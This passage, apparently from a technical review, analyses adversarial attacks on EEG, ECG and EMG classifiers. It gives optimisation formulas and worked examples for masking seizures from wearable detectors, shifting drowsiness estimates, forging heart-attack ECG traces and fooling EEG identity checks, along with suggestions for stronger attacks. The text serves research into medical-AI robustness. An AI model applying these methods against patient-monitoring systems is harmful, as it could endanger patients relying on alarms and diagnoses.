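The EEG models that researchers have attacked this way differ more from one another than the ECG classifiers do. One is a seizure detector simple enough for an exact solution. Others predict a number instead of a label, or convert the recording into maps of brain activity before classifying it. (The standard Carlini-Wagner attack also works on EEG classifiers, and *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) ran it beside FGSM and PGD.)

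### Masking a seizure

A person with epilepsy can wear a sensor that sends EEG to a phone, where software looks for seizures and alerts relatives or emergency services. Aminifar's 2020 paper *Minimal Adversarial Perturbations in Mobile Health Applications* calculated how little an attacker would have to change the signal on its way to the phone to make the software classify a seizure as normal brain activity.

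The detector is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Because a flat boundary in the raw samples was too simple for this task, Aminifar squared every sample first. The detector computes

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ² + b

and outputs "seizure" if the score is positive. Adding δ to the signal changes the score by a quadratic amount, and the search for the smallest δ is then generally non-convex. Aminifar therefore let the attacker multiply each sample by a gain instead. With gᵢ as the square of the gain on sample i, the problem becomes

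minimise ‖g − 1‖₂ subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ²gᵢ + b < 0 and 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ 2

The score is linear in g, so this problem is convex and a standard solver finds its global minimum. The limits allow the attacker to set a sample to zero or amplify it by a factor of up to √2, about 1.41.

Aminifar's method finds the exact minimum for squared gains, but this is not the smallest change in voltage. For example, a signal with samples 2 and 1, weights 1 and 4, and b = −7.2 has a score of 0.8. The method reduces both squared gains by 10%, which changes the samples by −0.103 and −0.051, an L2 norm of 0.115. The smallest additive perturbation is (−0.044, −0.082), with a norm of 0.093. Except in degenerate cases, the altered samples have the form xᵢ/(1 + μwᵢ), so finding this perturbation only requires searching for the number μ.

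The recordings came from CHB-MIT, a public collection of EEGs from 23 children and young adults with epilepsy. Aminifar left out three patients who generally had short seizures and used only the two channels that a wearable sensor called e-Glass records. Each segment had 1,000 samples per channel, or about four seconds.

The attack masked 70.3% of the seizure segments that the detector had labelled correctly for the median patient, and more than 40% for every patient. The median size of g − 1 was 1.7. If this change were spread evenly over 2,000 samples, each squared gain would change by 3.8% and each voltage by about 1.9%. The actual change is concentrated on tall peaks, because the solution alters each squared gain in proportion to wᵢxᵢ². In the example that Aminifar plots, most samples stay about the same and none is amplified by as much as 20%.

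The failures are puzzling. An exact method should fail only if no permitted gains work, but the attacker may set every gain to zero, which produces a flat line with a score of b. Any failure therefore implies that the detector would label a flat line as a seizure. Some of the trained detectors may have done this, or the experiment may have used an additional, unreported limit.

If an attacker suppresses the alarm, nobody comes to help during or after the seizure. Altered recordings could also mislead a doctor who adjusts medication based on how often seizures occur and how long they last. However, the 70.3% is measured per segment, and a one-minute seizure contains about 15 segments. If one detected segment were enough to trigger the alarm and each had an independent 70.3% chance of being masked, the attacker would hide the whole seizure only about 0.5% of the time. Aminifar did not simulate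 an alarm, and the true figure could be much higher because segments of one seizure resemble each other, the detector misses some segments anyway, and a real alarm may require several detections in a row.

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) provides a test framework that measures the share of whole seizures detected, the delay before detection and the number of false alarms per 24 hours, which are closer to what matters to a patient. Its attacks can push predictions towards "non-seizure", which hides seizures, or towards "seizure", which could flood caregivers with false alarms. But the framework includes only fixed-budget attacks, FGSM and PGD. Its PGD attack takes ten steps of 0.01, so unless it starts from a random point, it can't move any sample by more than 0.1, even though the listed budgets go up to 1.0.

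### Shifting a predicted number

Some EEG systems estimate a quantity, such as how drowsy a driver is. As with a forecasting model, the attacker has to define what counts as success. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, require the output to rise by at least a chosen amount t. (BCI stands for brain-computer interface.) Their version of the Carlini-Wagner objective is

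minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · max( g(x) + t − g(x + δ), 0 )

where g is now the model's output. The second term measures how far the output still is from the required value. Like the margin loss, it falls to zero once the attack has succeeded. Meng and colleagues kept the tanh substitution and the binary search for c, with nine search steps.

The size of the smallest perturbation depends on both the recording and t, the required shift in the model's output. For a linear model with weights w, its length is t/‖w‖, so doubling t doubles the length. For a drowsiness score, someone has to choose t by deciding how large an error would be dangerous, because the score has no natural threshold like the point where a classifier's label changes.

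Meng and colleagues used t = 0.2 on two tasks. One was to estimate the drowsiness of 15 people in a driving experiment from up to 32 channels of EEG. The other was to predict, from 64 channels, how quickly 17 people would respond to a visual signal. In both tasks, the models used each channel's average power in two frequency bands, 4–7 Hz and 7–13 Hz. Meng and colleagues tested ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, and a small neural network with two hidden layers.

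Meng and colleagues must have perturbed the EEG itself rather than these power values. Their comparison method, an iterated gradient-sign attack, never changed an input value by more than 0.03. If the inputs had been the two powers for each of 64 channels, the perturbation's L2 norm could not have exceeded 0.34, yet the reported norms go up to at least 7.8. The attack therefore appears to have computed gradients back through the power calculation to the recorded samples.

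The table gives the results for the neural network. "Same person" means the model was trained on other recordings from the person it was tested on, and "new person" means it was trained only on recordings from other people.

| Task | Tested on | Mean output before | Rise, Carlini-Wagner | Rise, gradient-sign | L2 norm, Carlini-Wagner | L2 norm, gradient-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Same person | 0.37 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0.59 | 1.73 |
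| Drowsiness | New person | 0.24 | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| Reaction time | Same person | 0.53 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 3.70 | 7.84 |
| Reaction time | New person | 0.53 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.53 | 2.31 |

Both attacks reached the required shift of 0.2 in more than 99% of cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack stopped almost exactly at that value, while the gradient-sign attack overshot it by 10% to 30%, probably because each step changes every sample at once and the last step goes past the target. The gradient-sign perturbations were also two to four times as large in L2 norm. Part of that gap arises because the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises L2, while the gradient-sign attack limits L∞.

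Random noise at least as large as either attack's perturbation never produced the required shift and left the average output unchanged. Most of the adversarial perturbations' energy was between 3 and 10 Hz, close to the bands the models took their inputs from.

A shift of 0.2 would raise the average drowsiness estimate by more than half. The models' typical error on unaltered recordings was 0.13 to 0.18 for people they had been trained on and 0.21 to 0.24 for new people, so a single altered estimate might look like an ordinary mistake. However, an attacker could push every estimate in the same direction.

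Meng and colleagues warn that a system that underestimates drowsiness could let a tired driver continue. However, their experiments only raised the system's output. They note that the method can also lower it, but they don't report how large those perturbations would be.

### Maps of brain activity

Doctors sometimes view EEG as brain electrical activity maps (BEAMs), coloured maps of the head that show where activity is strongest in each frequency band. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that detect epilepsy from these maps. They used 22-channel recordings from CHB-MIT, cut into five-second segments.

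Their system converts each second of EEG separately:

1. A wavelet transform splits each channel into four frequency bands between 0.5 and 30 Hz.
2. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in a band, and the system averages these into one power value.
3. For each band, the system places the 22 power values at their positions on a flattened head and interpolates between them to fill a map of 22 × 22 points.

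A segment of 28,160 samples thus becomes 440 power values, which the system expands into 9,680 map values.

Yu and colleagues state that this conversion from EEG to map is not differentiable. A Carlini-Wagner attack on the EEG needs gradients through every step between the samples and the logits, so a non-differentiable conversion blocks it. The attacker can still attack the map, where gradients exist, but the attack then minimises the change to the map instead of the change to the EEG.

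The attacker must also turn the altered map back into a signal. Yu and colleagues read the map perturbation at the 22 channel positions, which gives a change in power for each channel and band. They adjust the strength of the frequencies in each band to match, then reverse the Fourier and wavelet transforms to obtain an altered EEG.

An attack on the map can change all 9,680 values independently, but changes to the EEG affect those values only through the 440 powers, so much of the perturbation can be lost when it is carried over to the EEG. For example, if the attack raises the value at a channel's position and lowers the values around it, the signal can reproduce the increase but not the decreases, because the interpolation fills in the surrounding values.

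The table shows how often different methods changed the label given by the most accurate of the four networks, which combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and classified 94% of unaltered segments correctly. The limit ε applies to changes in map or power values, and the largest map value is 50.

| Method | Labels changed, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | RMS change to the map at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
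| FGSM on the map | 21% | 31% | 35% | 0.52 |
| PGD on the map | 41% | 51% | 53% | 0.37 |
| Carlini-Wagner on the map | 45% | 55% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Evolutionary search on the powers | 31% | 70% | 80% | 0.29 |

The Carlini-Wagner version was the most successful of the attacks on the map, and reduced the network's accuracy to 34% at the largest limit. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changed 17% of labels. The Carlini-Wagner version's 59% success rate is still far below the near-certain success of the attack on images and ECGs. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the perturbations worked before the conversion back, so the share that survives the conversion is unknown. The limit ε probably accounts for some of the failures too, since an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit. The paper doesn't explain how the limit entered the optimisation.

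The evolutionary search gives indirect evidence that the conversion matters. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines them and retains the better ones, so it needs no gradients. It changes the power values directly, which avoids the loss from converting between the map and the channels. At ε = 0.5, it changed more labels than the Carlini-Wagner version while changing the map less. But it did worse at ε = 0.1, so the conversion loss does not always determine the result.

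The FGSM and evolutionary versions of the altered EEGs changed only 1% to 3% of the labels given by networks that took the raw signal as input. Yu and colleagues did not test the Carlini-Wagner version on these networks. A map reduces each second of a channel to four numbers, and changing those numbers makes a frequency band slightly stronger or weaker without moving its waves in time. A network trained on the waveform may barely respond to such a change.

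These networks were not robust in general. When Yu and colleagues mixed in a perturbation computed on the raw-signal network, keeping the total change to the EEG the same, they changed 11% to 64% of that network's labels. The combined signal still fooled the map networks. A hospital that uses both kinds of model to check each other would therefore have little protection against an attacker who knows both.

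A better attack on the map networks is probably possible. The paper describes the conversion steps as linear operations, averages and absolute values, which all have usable gradients except where a value is exactly zero. An attacker who rebuilt the conversion in software that tracks gradients could run a Carlini-Wagner attack directly on the EEG and minimise δ itself. The 59% would then underestimate what a white-box attacker can achieve.

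The maps may also differ from those a doctor would use. CHB-MIT channels are bipolar, so each records the difference between two electrodes and has no single position on the head. Yu and colleagues matched the channels to standard electrode positions to draw the maps, but Mohammadi and Zarei consider it infeasible to convert the CHB-MIT recordings to single-electrode signals.

### Recent EEG attacks

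Most newer work on EEG uses fixed-budget attacks. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) tests a small convolutional network with gradient-based attacks such as FGSM. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) uses one-step FGSM with ε = 0.1 against models, including seizure detectors, built on large pretrained EEG networks.

An exception is a 2025 attack by Qian and colleagues on systems that identify people by their EEG. According to Cong and colleagues, the method builds a low-distortion perturbation from a limited number of queries, using only the labels that the system returns. It resembles the boundary attack that Lam and colleagues used on ECGs.

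A perturbation's frequency may matter as much as its size. In *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari attacked seizure classifiers trained on CHB-MIT with FGSM, PGD and perturbations restricted to certain frequencies. Changes between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage. The smoothness metric from *ECGadv* penalises slow changes least, so a Carlini-Wagner attack that minimised it might find perturbations of seizure recordings that are both smooth and effective.

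## What the attacker must know and control

The standard Carlini-Wagner attack on a signal assumes an attacker who has four things:

- the network's weights, to compute gradients
- the complete recording, because the attack optimises all samples of δ together
- write access to the signal before the network classifies it
- perfect alignment, so that every sample of δ meets the sample of x it belongs to

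Someone who edits a stored file has the last three automatically. Someone who tries to disturb a live measurement may have none of them.

### Editing a file or disturbing a measurement

Chen and colleagues describe an attacker for each situation. In the first, the attacker alters an existing digital recording. The attacker could be a cardiologist trying to mislead an insurer's claim-checking software, for instance by exaggerating a patient's symptoms to justify a larger bill, or a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a wearable patch or home monitor to a diagnosis system in the cloud. Both have the whole recording and can take their time, but neither necessarily knows the weights of the network they want to fool. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking a publicly available neural network.

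In the second scenario, the attacker adds a signal while the device is measuring, because the data are out of reach or to avoid leaving digital traces. Earlier researchers had shown that outside interference can corrupt the readings of cardiac devices, but they had not tried to steer a classifier towards a chosen label. Chen and colleagues name four difficulties. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, and the device filters whatever it picks up. The attacker has to prepare the perturbation from other recordings, because the heartbeats it will be added to have not happened yet. The attacker must also be near the patient, and the risk of discovery grows with the time spent there.

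In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) assume that the attacker can insert a module between the preprocessing and the classifier. They consider this realistic because many brain-computer interfaces send preprocessed signals to a computer, a phone or the cloud. An attacker with this access could make a wheelchair or exoskeleton malfunction, or cause a misdiagnosis in a patient with a disorder of consciousness. Because the attacker adds δ after preprocessing, the system's filters can't remove any part of it.

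An attacker with write access could also replace the whole recording with another patient's. This is a different threat because it doesn't rely on a mistake by the classifier. If the substitute shows atrial fibrillation and the network detects it, the network has classified the signal correctly, although the signal belongs to someone else. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or optimisation, and a more robust classifier would not prevent the attack. Comparing the recording with the patient's earlier ECGs can reveal the swap, if the system has any.

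### A perturbation prepared in advance

An attacker can't compute the standard perturbation δ until the recording is over, when it is too late to add it to the live signal. A faster computer wouldn't help, because even the first sample of δ depends on samples the device hasn't recorded yet.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, therefore compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every new trial (a short stretch of EEG that the system classifies). They look for a δ that changes as many labels as possible under a fixed budget:

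maximise the share of trials with C(xᵢ + δ) ≠ C(xᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The share of changed labels has no useful gradient, so the attacker instead minimises the average log-probability the network gives its original label over a set of training trials. After each step, the attacker clips the perturbation δ to the budget.

They tested three convolutional networks on three kinds of EEG, with ε = 0.2 in the units of the preprocessed signal. The table gives the results for motor imagery, where nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue. Each network's training and test trials came from the same person.

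| Network | Accuracy without attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | Same perturbation on every channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 61% | 47% | 25% | 36% |
| DeepCNN | 50% | 47% | 26% | 52% |
| ShallowCNN | 74% | 68% | 25% | 74% |

With four equally common classes, a network that gives every trial the same label scores 25%. If a universal perturbation pushes every trial towards "feet", the network will still be right about the trials in which the person imagined moving their feet. A perturbation computed separately for each trial doesn't have this limit and could in principle reduce accuracy to zero.

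The last column shows how much the attack depends on controlling each electrode separately. When Liu and colleagues added the same waveform to all 22 channels, two of the three networks lost no accuracy. The networks may rely mainly on differences between channels, which a shared waveform leaves unchanged. This matters for outside interference, which may reach all the electrodes in a similar form.

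Liu and colleagues also added a penalty on the perturbation's L2 norm, which brings their objective closer to that of Carlini and Wagner. They tested this on P300 recordings, which contain the brain's response when a person sees an image they are looking for. Compared with using an L∞ limit alone, adding the penalty roughly halved the perturbation's amplitude, raising the ratio of signal to perturbation from 14–15 decibels to 20–21. The networks' average accuracy under attack rose only from 17.2% to 17.9%.

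A universal perturbation for ECGs may have to be larger. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao claim that 10 microvolts is too little, but they give no success rate to support this. Their attack allows changes of up to 100 microvolts in the limb leads and one chest lead, and up to 200 microvolts in the other five chest leads. The resulting perturbation changed 82% of the labels given by the network used to compute it. On the same collection of recordings, it changed 58% of the labels from a residual network and 31% of those from a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. On two other collections, it changed 29% and 35% of the labels.

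These changes are visible. In 90% of the successful cases, the new label was myocardial infarction (a heart attack), because the perturbation raises the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike. Doctors also use a raised ST segment to diagnose heart attacks. Jia and Liao intend the altered ECG to mislead doctors as well as the network, and report that cardiologists found changes of this size consistent with real disease. If a doctor would also diagnose a heart attack from the altered trace, the network has classified it correctly, and the trace is closer to a forged ECG than to an adversarial perturbation.

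### Shifts, filters and other people's heartbeats

In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the perturbation starts at the same moment as the trial. An attacker might achieve this timing against an interface that flashes images, because each flash marks the start of a trial, but an ECG recorder gives no such cue.

In the four-sample example, a timing error of one sample makes the perturbation increase the correct class's lead. The correct class initially leads by 1, the weights are (4, −2, 2, −1), and the smallest perturbation that reduces the lead to zero is (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04). If this perturbation arrives one sample late, with its last value wrapping round to the front, it becomes (0.04, −0.16, 0.08, −0.08) and raises the lead to 1.72.

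The smallest perturbation that works at all four offsets lowers every sample by 1/3. Its L2 norm is 0.67, more than three times the original 0.2. If the system subtracts the signal's mean, it removes this perturbation, and no other perturbation works at all four offsets.

A deep convolutional network applies the same filters along the whole trace, so a perturbation that contains features of the target class can work at any position. This gives the attacker more freedom over where to place it than a linear model does, because a linear model ties each weight to a fixed position.

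Chen and colleagues search for such perturbations by averaging over time shifts. The method comes from research on physical objects that had to fool an image classifier from many angles. For a perturbation that arrives s samples late, the problem is

minimise D(δ) + c · averageₛ[ −log Fₜ(x + shiftₛ(h(δ))) ], subject to ε₁ < D(δ) < ε₂

D is the measure of size and h is the band limit described earlier, which removes the frequencies that an ECG recorder would filter out. At each step, the attack draws some shifts at random and follows the average gradient. (The formula in the paper shifts the ECG and the perturbation together, which would leave their relative timing unchanged. In the tests, only the perturbation moves, so the code probably does the same.)

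For each of the 12 combinations of original and target label, they computed ten perturbations, each from a single ECG. They passed each perturbation through either the filter from the search or a combination of two filters common in ECG processing. They then added it to 100 randomly chosen ECGs with the same original label, at 200 random shifts.

| Original label | Target label | Success with the search's own filter | Success with common ECG filters |
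|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Normal | 97.63% | 97.45% |
| Noise | Other rhythm | 98.70% | 98.76% |
| The ten remaining pairs | | 99.76% to 100% | 99.73% to 100% |

The second set of filters made almost no difference, so the perturbations don't depend on the exact filter the attacker assumed. Each percentage covers 200,000 combinations of perturbation, ECG and shift, but only ten perturbations. The 97.45% could mean that all ten failed occasionally, or that one failed about a quarter of the time.

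These perturbations lasted the full 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues also tried shorter ones, down to five seconds, because a shorter attack is harder to notice. In most cases the success rate fell a lot. It stayed nearly the same when the attack changed any of the other three labels to "other rhythm", perhaps because that class covers so many different patterns. It fell relatively slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network labels a whole recording as atrial fibrillation if part of it looks that way. By the same reasoning, making an arrhythmia look normal would take a longer perturbation than making a normal recording look like atrial fibrillation, because the unperturbed part would still show the arrhythmia.

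### Why the live attack no longer looks for the smallest change

Chen and colleagues use the lower bound ε₁ to make the perturbation large enough to survive most shifts and to work on other ECGs of the same class. The search must reject any smaller δ, even one that would change the label, so this is no longer a minimal-perturbation attack.

They also replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy tends to produce a larger δ than necessary, which is a drawback in a minimal-perturbation attack but useful here. A perturbation that pushes one ECG well past the decision boundary may still cause a misclassification when it is less effective on a different heartbeat. A margin loss with a large κ could also push the ECG well past the boundary, and would let the attacker set how far.

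Chen and colleagues don't report the values of ε₁ and ε₂ or the size of the perturbations they found, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. A perturbation strong enough to drown out the heartbeat would also be unaffected by shifts and work on every patient. Nobody checked whether the perturbations in this attack look suspicious, because the cardiologists and online participants in the studies judged only those made for stored recordings.

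The whole test was also a simulation, because Chen and colleagues lacked the equipment for a physical experiment. They added the shifted and filtered perturbations to stored ECGs, which leaves out any changes to a signal on its way into the device. The success rate on a live measurement could be much lower.

A physical test exists for electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles. In *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, Xie (2025) reports that radio interference lowered a gesture classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3%. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong gesture succeeded 25.6% of the time. Xie assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights, and computed the perturbation with PGD under a fixed budget. An attacker can therefore reach a classifier through the sensor, but with far less control over the perturbation than in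 the ECG simulation. The test doesn't show how well a Carlini-Wagner perturbation would survive the same route.

### What the attacker knows about the network

Zhang and Wu distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge: white-box, grey-box and black-box. A grey-box attacker has the developer's training data but not the network.

| What the attacker has | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
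| Architecture and weights | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Not needed | Yes | No |
| The network's responses to chosen inputs | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

A white-box attack may be realistic if the developer has published the network or someone has leaked it. A developer who wants to know the worst case can also use one. A grey-box attacker can train a substitute network on the target's training data, compute a perturbation on the substitute and rely on it transferring to the target. In Zhang and Wu's black-box attack, the attacker sends signals to the system, records its outputs and uses them to train the substitute. Someone who buys a commercial device could do this without seeing its software.

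The loss in an untargeted attack also contains the correct label, which an attacker may not know for a new EEG trial. Zhang and Wu use the network's prediction instead. A targeted Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't need the correct label, since its loss contains only the target and the logits.

### Why stopping at the boundary hurts transfer

With κ = 0, a Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the altered signal crosses one network's decision boundary. A second network trained for the same task has a slightly different boundary, so it may still classify the altered signal correctly.

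Suppose a second linear model gives the correct class the same lead of 1 but has weights (3, −3, 1, −2). The first model's smallest perturbation, (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04), lowers this lead by only 0.88, so the second model keeps the correct label. The second model is hardly more robust, since its own smallest perturbation has a length of 0.21, compared with 0.2 for the first. The first model's perturbation fails because its direction is slightly wrong for the second model's weights.

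Raising κ makes the perturbation longer without changing its direction in this example. The length grows in proportion to 1 + κ, so a κ of 0.14 is enough to change the second model's label. In general, if d is the distance to the second boundary and θ is the angle between the two models' weight vectors, the perturbation needs a length of

d / cos θ

Here θ is about 23 degrees and the required length is 0.23. At 80 degrees the required length would be nearly six times d, and at 90 degrees no κ would be large enough. A higher κ can therefore make up for moderate differences between models, but not for models that respond to unrelated features. The two networks in Carlini and Wagner's transfer test were each trained on half of the same data set, so they were probably similar.

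Chen and colleagues did not test transfer, but Liu and colleagues tested it on EEG with their universal perturbations. In the table, each row is a network under attack, and each column is a substitute design they trained on the same motor imagery data. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Network under attack | Random noise | Made on EEGNet | Made on DeepCNN | Made on ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
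| EEGNet | 47% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepCNN | 47% | 49% | 32% | 39% |
| ShallowCNN | 68% | 64% | 35% | 27% |

Transfer depended on which model the perturbations were made on. Those made on DeepCNN reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 31%, but those made on EEGNet lowered DeepCNN's accuracy no more than random noise did. An attacker who has to guess the architecture could therefore choose a substitute that hardly works. Perturbations made on a substitute with EEGNet's architecture reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 34%, compared with 25% for those made on EEGNet itself, so having the actual weights still helped.

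The universal perturbations also reduced the accuracy of older classifiers that are not neural networks. On the P300 recordings, one such classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to between 30% and 57%. On motor imagery, another classifier's accuracy fell from 58% to between 26% and 30%, but random noise of the same amplitude reduced it to 27%, so this result is not evidence of transfer.

Transfer can be much weaker for other time series. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on five networks using UWave, a set of three-channel series in eight classes. Perturbations made on a substitute produced the target label in 10.9% of cases on average, with a rate of 33% on an ordinary convolutional network and at most 7% on the other four. Ding and colleagues attribute the low rates to the variety of architectures, which makes it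 hard for one substitute to imitate them all.

Ding and colleagues' own method needs no substitute model. It changes stretches of the series, measures how the network's output responds and subdivides the most influential stretches until it finds individual samples worth altering. It then estimates the gradient at each of those samples in turn. This succeeded in 57.5% of cases, compared with 41.6% for white-box PGD. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the difference probably reflects the settings more than the value of knowing the weights. Their algorithm, as printed, applies the limit of 0.3 to the gradient used in each update, not to the total change, so the perturbations may have been larger than PGD's.

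### Transfer from public EEG encoders

Newer EEG systems give attackers a better starting point because many developers no longer train a network from scratch. They download a public encoder, a large network already trained on many EEG recordings, and adapt it to their own task. An attacker can download the same encoder even if the finished classifier is private.

Cong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this without sending a single query to the private classifier. Their attacker has the encoder's weights and a few labelled recordings for the same task, usually 20 per class. The encoder turns a recording into a list of features but doesn't assign labels, so the attacker has to construct a classifier from the labelled examples:

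1. Run the examples through the encoder and rescale the features so that those that vary most within a class don't dominate.
2. Average the rescaled features of each class to obtain a prototype.
3. Score a new recording by its cosine similarity to each prototype.

The attack treats these scores as logits and takes one FGSM step to increase the cross-entropy. An attacker could also use them in a Carlini-Wagner margin loss, but the scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so a κ above 2 would be unattainable.

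The private classifiers identified imagined movements, emotions or seizures. Cong and colleagues found that the attack lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the individual classes, by an average of 22.9 percentage points with three general-purpose encoders. The drop was 31.8 points when the developer had trained only a final layer and left the encoder unchanged, and 14.0 points when the developer had retrained the whole network. Retraining gives some protection because it moves the classifier away from the public encoder. An encoder built specifically for motor imagery had the largest drops, from 44 to 60 points.

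In most of these tests, the attacker's examples came from the same data set as the recordings under attack, which favors the attacker. For motor imagery, Cong and colleagues also tried examples from one person in a different data set. With 74 of these examples per class, the average drop was 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 points with 20 examples per class from the original data set.

The seizure results are harder to judge because, when Cong and colleagues tested the detectors on new patients, balanced accuracy was only 54% to 68% before the attack, and guessing gives 50%. The most accurate detector, which had seen other recordings from the same patients, fell from 85.5% to 63.4%. Another fell only from 81.8% to 77.4%. Both had been fully retrained, so the damage also depends heavily on the encoder.

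### Attacks with only "accept" or "reject"

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) attacked systems that use EEG to check a person's identity and reveal only whether they accept a recording. Each system measures how the recording's channels vary together and compares the result with a stored template for the person the user claims to be.

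The attacker starts from someone else's EEG and has eight ways to alter it, such as adding noise, shuffling segments or mixing in another recording. Over 1,000 attempts, a learning algorithm identifies which alterations the system accepts and favours those that change the signal least. Tapal and Bagley compared the results with those from an impostor submitting an unaltered recording. They set the threshold to reject about one in ten genuine recordings.

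| What people did during the recording | Unaltered impostor recordings accepted | Altered recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Watched a rapid series of images (two data sets) | 10.3% and 11.1% | 13.5% and 16.2% |
| Rested (four data sets) | 81.2% to 89.6% | 76.0% to 85.7% |
| Imagined hand movements (two data sets) | 0% and 7.4% | 0% and 5.4% |

The attack raised the acceptance rate only for the image data, by 3 and 5 percentage points. For resting EEG it slightly lowered it, because every option altered a recording that the system would probably have accepted anyway.

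Tapal and Bagley also tested a grey-box attack that borrows from Carlini and Wagner. The attacker trains a substitute for the system's scoring function on the recordings used for enrolment. A second network learns to produce perturbations that the substitute accepts, with a penalty on their size instead of a fixed limit. On the image data, the real system accepted 2.4% and 0% of the results, fewer than if the attacker had changed nothing. When the system used a linear support vector machine instead of a template, it accepted 19% to 20%, compared with about 1% for the trial-and-error attack. Which attack works better depends on the kind of system, so an attacker who doesn't know which kind is in use can't tell which attack to choose.

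For resting EEG, substitution is the main threat. The systems accepted about 46% of recordings from a different data set and task, even though the people in them had never enrolled. An attacker needs only an EEG with a compatible electrode arrangement.

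## Comparison with gradient-sign attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack usually minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation, while FGSM, BIM and PGD usually limit its L∞ norm. Some of the difference between their results therefore comes from the norm rather than from how well each attack searches. The effect of the norm can be isolated on a linear model, where both kinds of attack can reach their optimum.

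### Two answers to the four-sample example

In the four-sample example, the correct class leads by 1 and the weights are (4, −2, 2, −1). A gradient-sign attack moves every sample by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the lead by (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)ε = 9ε. The smallest ε that reaches the decision boundary is 1/9, so the perturbation is

δ = (−1, 1, −1, 1) / 9

| Attack | δ | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
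|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Gradient-sign | (−0.111, 0.111, −0.111, 0.111) | 0.222 | 0.111 |

The Carlini-Wagner perturbation is the smallest possible in L2, and the gradient-sign perturbation is the smallest possible in L∞. The gradient-sign perturbation is 11% larger than the Carlini-Wagner perturbation in L2, while the Carlini-Wagner perturbation is 44% larger in L∞.

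The gradient-sign step changes the first and fourth samples by the same amount, although the change to the first closes four ninths of the classification margin and the change to the fourth closes only one ninth. The Carlini-Wagner solution instead puts 64% of its squared L2 norm into the first sample and 4% into the fourth.

The equal steps also give the perturbation a recognisable shape. In this example it is a zigzag, because neighbouring weights have opposite signs. On a longer recording it is a square wave that jumps by 2ε wherever the gradient changes sign. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a saw-tooth pattern that makes FGSM easy to detect in time series. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation also alternates here, but it barely changes the samples that have little effect on the network.

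For a linear model with n weights, the L2 norm of the smallest gradient-sign perturbation exceeds the true L2 minimum by the factor

√n · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same size, and 2 × 5/9 = 1.11 in the example. If the weights follow a normal distribution, it is about 1.25 for a recording of any length. For a factor of 10, the model would have to rely on about 1% of the samples and ignore the rest. Deep networks are not linear, but a tenfold difference in L2 is still a reason to check whether the comparison was fair.

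### A tenfold gap on EEG

*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Chen and Wu, reports a gap of this size. They attacked three convolutional networks on two EEG data sets, testing each network on a person whose recordings were not in its training data. The first data set contains brain responses to good or bad feedback, and the second contains brain activity recorded while people imagined four movements.

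FGSM and PGD had a budget of ε = 0.1, and PGD took 30 steps of 0.01. Chen and Wu ran the Carlini-Wagner attack without a limit and then clipped its perturbations to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. All three attacks reduced accuracy to 0.4% or less, but their perturbations had very different L2 norms.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy before | L2, FGSM | L2, PGD | L2, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
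| Feedback | EEGNet | 66% | 12.07 | 11.87 | 1.16 |
| Feedback | DeepCNN | 66% | 11.88 | 11.02 | 1.31 |
| Feedback | ShallowCNN | 68% | 12.00 | 10.55 | 1.37 |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 45% | 7.50 | 6.75 | 0.39 |
| Imagined movement | DeepCNN | 44% | 7.45 | 7.07 | 0.92 |
| Imagined movement | ShallowCNN | 45% | 7.42 | 6.79 | 0.77 |

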